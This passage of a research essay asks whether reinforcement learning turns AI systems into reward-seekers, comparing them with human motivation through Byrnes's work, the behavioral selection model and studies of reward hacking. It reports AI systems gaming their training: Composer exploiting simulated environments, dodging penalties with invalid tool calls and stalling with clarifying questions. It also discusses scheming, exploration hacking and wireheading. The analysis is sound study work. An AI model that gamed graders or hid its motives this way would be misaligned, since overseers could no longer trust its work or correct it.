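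This makes people less likely to exploit their rewards, but reward is still one of their motives. Byrnes describes two social drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Sympathy Reward comes from thinking that someone you like is happy, and Approval Reward from thinking that someone you admire thinks well of you. You can get a little Approval Reward without an audience by imagining how you would look to a friend. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that he wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, and he calls it an addiction shared by almost the whole species. Someone who helps a neighbour partly for this feeling is closer to a reward-seeker than someone who thinks only about the neighbour.

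People can also cheat on rewards that depend on thoughts, by thinking about something else. Byrnes says that people often decide, without quite noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that the decision depends partly on which feels better. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter concluded that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which people absorb into their model of the world and only later come to feel strongly about. The slavery example is a serious problem for any account that explains morality mainly by innate sympathy, because the slaves' faces and voices should have triggered that sympathy.

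Byrnes also worries that human decency may depend on a small risk of getting caught. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. Imagining this might not deter someone so powerful that discovery was inconceivable. But he also notes that people can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, which suggests that the motive doesn't always require a real chance of being caught. He leaves the question open. If innate drives need occasional contact with people who could object, then both the drives and the social setting help explain why people are not reward-seekers.

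### Does pretraining give a language model something like innate drives?

A language model has no hypothalamus, but it begins reinforcement learning already able to imitate the people in its pretraining text, many of whom love their children, keep promises and feel guilty about cheating. The commenter who emphasised culture argued that models such as Claude already reason about unfamiliar moral problems using intuitions that come partly from pretraining. Those intuitions also come from sources such as later training on feedback from an AI model that applies written principles. The commenter saw no clear reason why such training couldn't give AI systems decent social instincts. That is plausible if people learn much of their morality from culture, because a language model trains on much of the same culture.

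The comparison between people and AI systems is closest for built-in motives. A pretrained model, like a baby, has tendencies that did not come from reward. In the toy model, these tendencies would help set the starting odds that a network works for the grader's approval. Those odds would be low for a network that mostly imitates conscientious programmers. But the pretraining text also describes people who work only for marks or bonuses, and a model can imitate them too.

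The comparison with a rich reward function is much weaker. Innate drives keep producing rewards throughout life. Someone who neglects friends for a month feels lonely. Work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which Asterisk also cites, identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. Pretraining produces no such feeling. Once reinforcement learning starts, the only rewards come from the graders, and if these reward cheating, they can gradually remove a reluctance to cheat that the model learned from text. A penalty for moving away from the earlier model would slow this down, but some developers no longer use one.

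The closer counterpart to an innate drive is a reward that developers design. A model that learns from human feedback gets something a little like approval, since its reward predicts what people will like. But the reward depends on what people see, not on whether the model knows it is misleading them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" and says that nearly all the reward functions in research on reinforcement learning and language models are of this kind. With a behaviorist reward, punishing a model for lying gives it the same training signal as punishing it for getting caught.

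Byrnes expects AI systems with behaviorist rewards to become deceptive. He expects the same of future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. So on his account, the amount of reinforcement learning matters for language models, even though he puts so much weight on the kind of reward.

### What does this leave for intensity to explain?

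Innate drives make the human case weaker evidence that networks won't become reward-seekers, because networks lack whatever drives protect people. They also make it weaker evidence that optimization intensity matters. If people would care about the world even if reward had trained them more intensely, the fact that they care about it is little evidence that light training is the reason.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that people would care about the world if light training leaves motives mostly alone, and a 20% chance if even light training produces reward-seekers and innate drives don't help. Observing that people do care about the world then multiplies the odds that intensity matters by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which would move someone who started at 50% to 82%. If innate drives raise the 20% to 70%, the factor is only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, and the same person would end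 up at 56%.

Networks could still end up closer to reward-seekers than people do. This might happen even at modest optimization intensity, if innate drives are the main thing that keeps people from becoming reward-seekers. Intensity and drives can also both matter, because the reward function determines which motives are rewarded and the amount of learning determines how closely a learner comes to match that function.

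Separating the effect of innate drives from that of reinforcement would require changing one while holding the other fixed. People with psychopathy learn from reward for as long as anyone else but have much less compassion, so if they pursue their own rewards more single-mindedly, that suggests that innate drives make the difference. Addictive drugs produce unusually strong rewards in people whose innate drives are otherwise normal, and some users come to put the drug ahead of their own children, which suggests that stronger reinforcement can overcome the drives. Both comparisons are confounded, since psychopathy involves more than a lack of compassion and drugs alter the brain in many ways. Researchers can run a much better-controlled test with language models by training copies of one pretrained network on the same rewards for different lengths of time.

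## What difference does learning throughout life make?

Length of training may be the weakest part of the argument from intensity, because the brain adjusts a person's desires from infancy until death. Most language models stop learning from reward before release, and their weights stay fixed while people use them. If reward gradually turns learners into reward-seekers, an 80-year-old has had far longer to become one than any language model, yet most 80-year-olds still care about many things besides reward.

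### Byrnes's two learning algorithms

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the fullest account of what these lifelong changes do. It covers brains and a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn as Byrnes thinks brains do. The account doesn't apply neatly to language models, where a single update can change knowledge and motives together.

On this account, a brain runs two learning algorithms every second of its life. One learns about the world from the senses and finds plans that suit the person's current beliefs and desires. The other adjusts those desires to fit the reward function. If someone tells you the capital of Uganda is Kampala, your beliefs change but your desires don't. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you start wanting to do it again. Desires can also fade, as when a depressed person finds old pleasures unpleasant and stops wanting them.

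Byrnes thinks the desire-adjusting algorithm is temporal-difference learning or something similar. If we leave out later rewards, each experience changes the appeal of an activity like this:

new appeal = old appeal + learning rate × (reward − old appeal)

Suppose rock climbing's appeal to you starts at 2 units, because it looks tiring, but every session gives you 8 units of reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the appeal rises to 2.6 after one session and 3.14 after two. The gap between appeal and reward starts at 6 units and falls to about 0.7 after 20 sessions and about 0.03 after 50. The longer the algorithm runs, the more closely desires fit the reward function.

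Over-sculpting happens when a learner's desires fit the reward function so closely that the learner exploits the function's errors. Byrnes imagines an AI system that gets reward for positive human feedback and secures it by kidnapping people's families. Under-sculpting happens when desires stop changing too early, so they depend on which experiences happened to come first.

Suppose two copies of the coding agent get the same tasks in a different order, one starting with careful tests and the other with tests that are easy to cheat. If developers stop changing the copies' desires halfway through, the first may want working code and the second may want to pass the tests. With enough further training on the full mixture, both should end up wanting roughly what the mixture rewards. Byrnes notes that this makes over-sculpted learners easier to reason about in advance, since one can work out from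 the reward function what would score well.

He thinks a worse problem with under-sculpting is that a fixed desire can come to mean something else. Suppose developers make an AI system want to be helpful and then prevent that desire from changing. Helpfulness is a loose bundle of associations that shift as the system learns more about the world. In an odd case, such as whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, some of the associations favour acting and others don't. A person would think it over and keep checking how each option feels, which means consulting their reward function. An AI system without human social instincts has nothing equivalent to consult.

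### Would it help to stop early?

If too much adjustment causes over-sculpting, developers could turn it off after a while. Byrnes thinks an AI system has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but its desires could stay as they are. The system might not lose much ability this way, because planning with foresight doesn't require new desires, although forming habits does.

Statisticians use a similar trick called early stopping. A model fitted to noisy data tends to learn the broad pattern first and the noise later, so it often makes better predictions if training stops before it learns the noise. John Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) describes a comparable hope for AI motives, that the system might first learn a fairly simple desire that matches human values, and only later the more complicated aim of exploiting how people collected the training data.

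Byrnes doubts that the intended desire is simpler. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a learner to keep track of what another person believes. He expects the learner to pick up the second aim first, because people are visibly annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. If so, the learner goes wrong with the first update, and stopping early preserves the mistake.

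This also weakens the contrast between a brain that keeps changing and a released model that doesn't. Fixed weights stop reward from making the model's motives worse, but they also preserve whatever motives it had at release. If the coding agent was already seeking the grader's approval at release, it will keep seeking it for as long as people use it. The comparison therefore has to be about how far reward has moved each learner's motives, which depends only partly on how many years the learning took.

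Byrnes has more hope for stopping some updates and allowing others, which is how he thinks human social instincts work.

### The first cigarette

People can also stop some updates themselves. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted, which is a real-life version of leaving Turner's blueberry in its maze. If he smoked a cigarette, his brain would probably reward it, and he would want another. He foresees this and turns down the first one, so the reward never arrives and his desires don't change. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, which means avoiding certain experiences because they would change what one wants.

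In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes explains why a person may avoid a drug that their brain's reward function would rate highly. People choose based on desires they have already learned, which in this case weigh against taking the drug. The reward function can change those desires only after the person has taken it. An 80-year-old may therefore have had billions of updates, none of them from cigarettes or heroin.

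Learners differ in whether they want to protect their desires from change. Byrnes describes a man who is desperate to prevent nuclear war and is leading a long disarmament project. He would refuse a drug or a meditation course that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because then the project would fail. But people often welcome changes in their desires as they age, and say they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic would call this a rationalization, since people have little choice about changing. He still takes it as evidence that even intelligent, ambitious agents don't always resist such changes.

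Even in a brain that is always learning, a desire can escape correction without anyone intending it. If just thinking of a spider causes alarm, each encounter with a harmless garden spider brings a bad feeling that seems to confirm the fear. Byrnes says such a reaction can survive thousands of repetitions, and changing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

### Could a network do the same?

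A person who doesn't want to smoke can leave a party where others are smoking. A network in training has less freedom, because its developers choose the situations it faces. A coding agent, for example, can't skip a task whose tests are easy to cheat. But it could still decline to cheat, and because reinforcement learning usually works on the network's own attempts, training can't reinforce cheating that never happens.

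According to Byrnes, deliberate avoidance requires an agent that understands itself and its situation, can act with foresight, is extremely consistent, and already has a desire that the update would damage. Under GRPO, if all eight attempts at a very hard task are honest and fail, the agent learns nothing from the task. If one attempt cheats and passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65. Training pushes harder towards a success the rarer it is within its group, so when two attempts pass, each gets only +1.73.

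An agent that cheated in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts would cheat about 768 times in a run as long as the larger Olmo model's original run. If it cheated mainly on tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, those attempts would often be the only successes in their groups, and training would reinforce them. On easier tasks, honest attempts would also pass, so training would reinforce those too. Even if an agent never cheated, developers could change its behavior by training the network to imitate examples that someone else wrote.

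Such restraint can be good or bad, depending on the desire it protects. Ryan Greenblatt calls something similar "exploration hacking", and people usually worry that an AI system with bad motives would avoid the experiences that could correct them. But an AI system with good motives could use the same method to avoid learning to cheat.

Some models already meet part of the condition. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on the coding model Composer at Cursor, says that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is real or simulated, and that it tries tricks to get more reward when it recognises a simulated one. It understands its situation but doesn't hold back, which makes it more like a person who recognises the cigarette and lights it.

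A network can also affect which of its experiences change its weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they used to discard any attempt in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad outcomes. Nothing suggests that Composer was protecting a desire, and reward alone explains the behavior well enough. But the behavior kept certain outcomes from changing the weights, as deliberate avoidance would.

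### Addiction

For people who do take the drug, addiction is one of the clearest cases of reward reshaping desire. Someone with no initial interest in cigarettes can end up planning the day around them. A habit formed in months can outweigh desires that took decades to develop. This fits the claim that intensity matters, because the strength of the drug's effect on the brain's reward system matters more here than how long the person has lived.

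It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking. Many smokers crave cigarettes they hardly enjoy, and they want a cigarette in particular, not whatever would produce the most reward. Reinforcement has given them a very strong desire for one thing. The coding agent would be similar if training left it with an ingrained habit of writing expected answers into its functions but no interest in what else a grader might like.

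Addiction doesn't always destroy a person's other desires. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. They are in effect editing their reward function to match what they want on reflection. If a network edited its own reward function, developers would rightly be alarmed, even if its reasons were good.

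### What do the extra years add?

If a brain updates its desires once every waking second, it makes about 1.7 billion updates in 80 years. The larger Olmo model's original reinforcement learning run had 750. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a brain's update may be tiny and each network update combines about a thousand attempts. But the reply is right that people get an enormous number of updates over a lifetime.

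These updates push in different directions, because a person moves between schools, jobs and friends, and flattery that pleases one boss may irritate the next. In the toy model, each update added 0.001 to the log-odds of the favoured policy. A network that makes 10,000 updates with one flawed grader moves by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If a person instead makes 100 updates in each of 100 situations, and each situation is as likely to punish flattery as to reward it, then each moves the log-odds by 0.1 up or down. These movements mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of √100 × 0.1 = 1, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The person would need ten times as many updates in every situation to move as far as the network, and half the time the movement would be away from flattery.

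This protects people from specializing in exploiting one grader's flaws, but not from a more general kind of reward-seeking. Flattery may fail with half of all bosses, but working out what each boss rewards helps with all of them. As in Cotra's argument about varied tasks, a changing life could strengthen that strategy more than a uniform life would. Something else has to explain why most people don't become thoroughly calculating, perhaps innate drives or the fact that people partly choose what they learn from.

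Someone who values honesty can leave a job that rewards lying, and then the job stops shaping them, but the coding agent can't opt out of a batch of badly tested tasks. People don't always use this freedom to move away from reward, though. A gambler who goes to the casino every weekend is choosing an experience that reinforces gambling. People's desires affect which experiences they have, and the experiences then strengthen some of those desires, so early differences between people can grow. Many people also have little choice about where they work or whom they spend time with.

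In everyday experience, people don't obviously become steadily more calculating with age, as they should if more years of learning always meant more reward-seeking. This is poor evidence, though, because older people also have more foresight and different drives. Byrnes's account doesn't strictly predict such a trend, either. A grandmother whose brain rewards her for her grandchildren's happiness could have desires that fit her reward function almost perfectly and still be thinking about her grandchildren rather than the reward. A close fit becomes a problem when the reward function has errors worth exploiting, and a network's grader may have more of those than a brain's reward function does.

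So the reply works against an argument based only on the number of updates, but it is much weaker against one based on many updates coming from the same few graders in situations the learner can't leave.

### AI systems that keep learning

Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, would give networks the long training that people have. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it.

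According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers in January 2026 usually trained a model, froze its weights, tested it and released it. If they collected user feedback, they used it to train a separate new version. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up in stored text without changing its weights. Continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models.

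Stored text can still change how a system behaves. For example, several copies of Anthropic's coding agent can work from one shared file of notes. People disagree about how far this could go. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that a model with no linear algebra in its training couldn't master the subject from textbooks and its own notes, because it would have to interpret them anew for every token it wrote. A person would come to understand the subject over weeks as her brain changed. A commenter replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that it could understand quickly. For motives, the important difference is that notes don't subject the model's weights to any further training by reward.

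Cursor went further with Composer by repeatedly updating it from live use. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from people using the current version, turn the users' reactions into rewards, and adjust the weights. They test the new version and release it if it isn't noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so at full pace it could produce around 1,750 versions a year. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. This is continual learning in batches, whereas a brain changes during a conversation.

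Composer also learns from far more people than anyone could meet. Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that a cycle covers 2 billion tokens and each interaction takes 20,000. Each cycle would then include 100,000 interactions. Five cycles, which take about a day, would provide slightly more feedback than a person gets in 80 years, if that person sees one clear outcome per waking hour.

In 2026, other developers were still working towards AI that learns more like people do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* reported on a transcript, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, that attributes a similar priority to the company's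 founder, Liang Wenfeng.

If these efforts succeed, much of a model's training may happen in places that its developers didn't choose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series introduced in Subramani and Arike's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, expects such a model to become more like whatever scores well at its job. It notes that people paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and that salespeople often get better at manipulation. A model could change in the same way, without any innate drive to make it feel bad about it. How far it could change depends on whether developers limit the updates, and the post considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release models whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable.

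Live use exposes some cheating that a simulation would miss. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempt to hack the reward reveals a flaw that the team can fix. Yet one of their examples suggests that users may not notice. Composer got no penalty for code it didn't write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A single clarifying question seems reasonable to a user. The team found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward.

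Developers could use the same five-hour cycle to correct bad motives soon after they appear, which nobody can do for a person. But their methods may need to change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, warns that many alignment and evaluation techniques assume a single model that stays the same. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* thought that models which already hack their rewards would probably start wireheading if they learned continually. Someone replied that a model doesn't need continual learning to tamper with its reward, and that a continual learner may have no access to the mechanism that sets its reward. They still accepted that continual learning makes it more likely that someone will give a model outright control over its reward, or that the model will understand the mechanism well enough to take control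 of it.

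## Would stronger optimization favour reward-seeking over other motives?

Suppose training does optimize networks much harder than life optimizes people. We could then infer a lot about how a network behaves on its training tasks, but much less about why. Say one of the tests for the date function wrongly requires it to accept 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. Enough training should produce an agent that passes this test. The agent might want the score, want something later on that a high score makes possible, or just have a habit of doing whatever makes tests pass. All three agents would get the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for selecting among them, however long training goes on.

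The agent that wants a correct function does worse, because it loses a point for rejecting the date. Stronger optimization therefore selects against the motive the developers intended, but it doesn't necessarily replace that motive with reward-seeking.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to predict which motives survive training. In their model, many computations inside a network, called cognitive patterns, together produce its behaviour. A pattern can be as narrow as closing every bracket or as broad as wanting reward. The model predicts that a pattern will gain influence if it leads to actions that increase its influence.

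For the coding agent, the chain of causes looks like this:

1. A pattern leads the agent to an action, such as accepting the impossible date.
2. The action affects the test results and, on some tasks, the score from a reward model.
3. These scores determine the reward for the episode.
4. The update strengthens the patterns that led to high reward.
5. Those patterns then influence the released model, and through it the world.

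Judging a motive means finding its aim on or near this chain and asking whether an agent that pursued that aim competently would also gain influence. Sometimes the answer depends on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it gains no influence by doing so, because the edit doesn't change the reward that training uses. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive.

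Mallen and Shlegeris find three families of motives that do equally well. Fitness-seekers want reward itself or something close to it on the causal chain, such as influence on the released model. Schemers want something that comes after release. For example, an agent might want a certain programming language to take over the world's software, and earn reward now to keep its influence later. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives. An agent might want to satisfy tests when it writes code and to sound confident when it chats, and with the right mix it can earn as much reward as an agent that wants reward. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that cares about reward hacking when it codes but behaves well in chat.

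They use "reward-seeker" only for agents in the first family. Højmark and colleagues' broader definition also includes schemers, which leaves a kludge as the main alternative to reward-seeking.

The families lead to different behaviour after release. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen explains that a competent agent that wants reward has a reason to find new ways of getting it when they become available. An agent with a collection of habits tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue a strategy it has never needed before.

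### One simple goal, and no unused reasoning

The main reason to expect training to produce a fitness-seeker or a schemer is that each has a single goal that applies to every task. As in Cotra's argument about varied tasks, every task can strengthen such a goal, while a narrow motive is strengthened only by the tasks it fits.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn general patterns instead of memorising their training text. A commenter replied that models do memorise some documents word for word, and that larger models seem to memorise a larger share. A large network may therefore have room for many narrow motives.

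A different argument favours fitness-seekers over schemers. Redwood Research points out that a schemer needs some extra reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal". If seeking reward is always the best strategy during training, this reasoning never changes what the agent does, so it may fade and leave an agent that wants reward for its own sake. The argument depends on the extra reasoning taking up time or capacity that the network could use for something else, because otherwise training would put little pressure on the network to lose it.

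A counterargument is that there are far more possible long-term goals than versions of wanting reward, and nearly any long-term goal could produce a schemer. A commenter objected that such counting arguments aren't valid without an account of which networks training tends to find.

Both arguments against kludges are weak if training offers only a few kinds of incentive. Narrow habits are also faster, because an agent that automatically does what passes a test doesn't have to think about graders. Mallen and Shlegeris consider it highly plausible that developers use so few kinds of reward function that one motive for each would be enough. This is a problem for the argument from intensity, because the concentrated feedback networks get comes from a handful of graders, which a few narrow motives can satisfy.

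Training might also change what an agent believes rather than what it wants. An agent that loses a point because its function rejects 29 February 1900 may conclude that the developers want the function to accept that date. It would then score as well as a reward-seeker while still trying to do what the developers want, and it might stop accepting the date if someone convinced it that they didn't want this.

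So the case for the first family is suggestive at best. Redwood Research says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable systems won't show the highest-scoring behaviour, because developers won't optimize them arbitrarily hard. They compare a motive's success in training to the evidence in Bayes' rule, which has to be combined with how likely the motive was to begin with.

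### What happens when two motives tie?

As Wang and colleagues' path-finding experiments suggested, more training can favour one of two motives even if both earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows this with a network that chooses among a few options. Each option has a strength, and a stronger option has a higher chance of being the network's choice. Each update changes the strength of an option by an amount proportional to

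chance of choosing the option × (its reward − the average reward).

Two options with the same reward have the same second factor, so the more common one gets a bigger push and becomes more common still. Geodesic shows that the motives behind an action can follow the same pattern.

As an illustration, suppose the coding agent fails 90% of the time at first. It succeeds 6% of the time because it wants the function to work and 4% of the time because it wants the grader's approval. Both motives earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. Geodesic's formula then gives these results:

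| Failure rate | Successes from wanting the function to work | Successes from wanting approval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (start) | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 82% | 18% |
| 1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% |

If the starting figures were reversed, wanting approval would win by the same margins. In a tie, stronger optimization magnifies whatever lead a motive had before reinforcement learning began, so it can make a network less of a reward-seeker than lighter training would. When training estimates its updates from small groups of attempts, chance can also lead two runs with the same starting point to different winners.

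The result changes if the rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns 0.8 on average and hacking earns 1. If hacking is rare at first, the network learns to work honestly, then shifts sharply towards hacking as training continues. More optimization therefore favours hacking here, but not necessarily reward-seeking, since narrow habits can also produce hacking.

Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove anything about language models, but it also cites an experiment on a real one. Researchers built a language model that acted as a mixture of several policies, then trained it on questions that began with one of two fixed phrases but were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning with one phrase reduced performance with the other to zero, because the reward favoured a policy that did well with the first phrase regardless of how it did with the second. The researchers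 had deliberately put these policies into the model, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is common.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied goals that had not been deliberately instilled. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on two different objects in turn. An agent that reaches a red cross gets the same reward whether its goal is crosses or red things. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after being trained on another. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences significantly. These small maze agents are very different from a model that has read about graders, but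 their goals depended on which features stood out and which goal came first, as well as on what earned reward.

### Reward for an action and reward for an episode

Even an agent that cares about reward could care about different versions of it. Redwood Research distinguishes reward on the whole episode from the return on a single action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow that action, with later ones counting for less:

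*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward right after the action and γ is the discount factor. In basic policy-gradient training, the return determines how strongly an update reinforces each action, so a network might come to care about the return on its current action rather than the episode as a whole.

Suppose the coding agent writes a draft in step 1 and finishes the function in step 2, with a reward after each step and a discount factor of 0.5.

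| Step 1 | Reward after step 1 | Reward after step 2 | Reward on the episode | Return on step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick draft | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 |
| Careful draft | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 |

An agent that wants the most reward on the episode writes the careful draft, while one that wants the highest return on its first action writes the quick one. But if the grader gives all the reward at the end, both agents write the careful draft, because with a discount of 0.5 the return on the first action is 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the careful draft and 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 for the quick one. Language-model training usually gives one final reward and applies no discount, so the return on every action equals the reward on the episode. The two motives then lead to the same behaviour, and training can't favour either one on the basis of reward.

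Details of the algorithm can make reinforcement diverge from reward. PPO, for example, limits how far a single update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Beyond that point, a higher return brings no more reinforcement. GRPO reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is within its group, so an attempt that could somehow make the others fail would get more reinforcement for the same reward. Redwood Research therefore lists wanting to score higher than other attempts as a possible motive.

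A network may also seek reward beyond the current episode. Anders suggests in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) that models may start out caring about reward for every copy that shares their weights, because pretraining text often refers to an AI system by name as if it were one individual. This motive may survive if training puts little pressure on it.

Redwood Research concludes that wanting reward on the episode isn't especially favoured among these motives. This does little to weaken the argument from intensity, because an agent with any of these motives tries to work out what training will reinforce and acts accordingly.

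### How a network can learn to pursue reward with fixed weights

In all these cases, selection happens through updates to the weights. But reinforcement learning can also produce a network that keeps adjusting its behaviour to reward after its weights stop changing. A simple example comes from the forum commenter who argued that a method without planning can produce a network that plans.

It uses a bandit problem, a repeated choice among levers that pay out at unknown rates. If the left lever pays better than the right, reward trains a simple network with no memory to pull the left lever, but the network never represents reward. If someone then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left, and further training only slowly undoes the habit.

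Now suppose a network has a memory and can see its recent choices and rewards, and that the reward keeps switching between the levers during training. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then abruptly changes to the other one, even with its weights frozen. It has learned a procedure for working out which lever currently gives the reward.

Bayes' rule shows when it should switch. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the levers swap about once in 1,000 pulls. After a long run of success, the odds that they have just swapped are 1 to 999. A pull is four times as likely to fail on the bad lever as on the good one, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. After five failures in a row, the odds of a swap are 1,024 to 999, so it should switch.

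Over many swaps, a network that always pulls left is rewarded 50% of the time, while one that follows its recent rewards is rewarded nearly 80% of the time. That difference is large enough that training can easily favour the second network. If the levers never swap, always pulling left is rewarded 80% of the time, and following recent rewards adds nothing. A billion more pulls would only strengthen the habit of pulling left, so the variety of training can matter more than the amount.

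*RL²* (2016) trained a network with memory on randomly generated bandit problems. On new problems, the network did almost as well as human-designed algorithms with mathematical guarantees. But this is a modest kind of reward-seeking. The commenter noted that the switching network could be replaced by a single line of code that repeats the last choice while recent rewards are high and switches otherwise. That rule wouldn't search for any other way to get reward.

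The network also has to receive its rewards as input. A language model normally doesn't, but a coding agent receives something close to them whenever it runs the tests.

Experiments have given mixed results on how well language models can learn from rewards in their prompts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 its own earlier attempts at arithmetic puzzles, with a score next to each step. It solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 rounds, compared with 49% for choosing the best of many separate attempts. Performance dropped when the researchers left out the scores.

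Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, replaced true rewards with reversed or random ones. Seeing earlier attempts with true rewards helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and task, but true rewards beat both reversed and random ones in only 14 of those 147. The models largely copied what they saw. In a separate test, labelling every attempt a failure reduced exact copying only from about 30% of answers to 27%.

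False rewards are a better test of whether the number matters, but Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models, none trained specifically to learn this way. Their results suggest that language models don't pursue a reward just because they can see it. Even a model that uses scores well when prompted to may not be motivated by them otherwise.

### How much variety would it take?

Networks trained to predict, without reward, can also either store answers or learn a general procedure. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 of them on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Whether a network learned to work out a new task from examples depended on both the number and diversity of its training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise found that more diverse tasks shifted networks from memorising to generalising.

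*Physics of RL* (2026) applies this idea to reward-seeking with a toy model that divides a network's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both kinds improve with practice, and practice in one environment helps in others. Reasoning about reward is more likely to become dominant as the number of environments grows, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skill does. With enough environments, it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. But an infinitely long training run needn't produce a reward-seeker, since a network could in principle memorise a good action for every training environment.

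The result depends heavily on those two conditions, which nobody has yet tested. A commenter noted that arithmetic probably carries over well too and isn't reward-seeking. Mallen commented that narrower drives might make the most effective strategies easier to find. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that agents with more varied training started new tasks at a higher level, but with too much variety their success on new tasks stopped improving.

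If variety matters this much, a long run with the same few graders may teach a system to exploit those graders without making it a general reward-seeker. A person's life is much more varied than that. People notice within a few visits that a favourite restaurant has got worse and go somewhere else, much as the network switches levers. So people have the kind of procedure that changing rewards can teach, but they often use it to find good food and company without thinking about reward.

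Selection on behaviour may also explain only part of human motivation. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen attributes a huge amount of human motivation to cultural evolution, and expects culture to shape AI motives too once AI systems are coherent and stable enough to take part in it. He thinks reflection might even be the dominant cause of what AI systems want.

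## Does more reinforcement learning make language models more reward-seeking?

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can give an early checkpoint and a late one the same test to see whether the later one is more reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's model o3 and found that it was. A course project that did the same with Olmo 3 found no such change. These tests and related studies of cheating can show what reinforcement learning does to a network, but they don't compare models with people, so they can't show whether the network ends up closer to a reward-seeker than a person does.

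### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader rewards good work, the coding agent that wants the date function to work behaves like the one that wants the grader's approval. If both come to believe that the grader rewards something else, only the one that wants approval has a reason to change its behaviour. The experiment, which Højmark and colleagues summarise on OpenAI's blog, therefore measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

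The easiest way to change those beliefs would be to describe the grader in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the description, or may recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A simple test would have counted its siding with users as loyalty to them.

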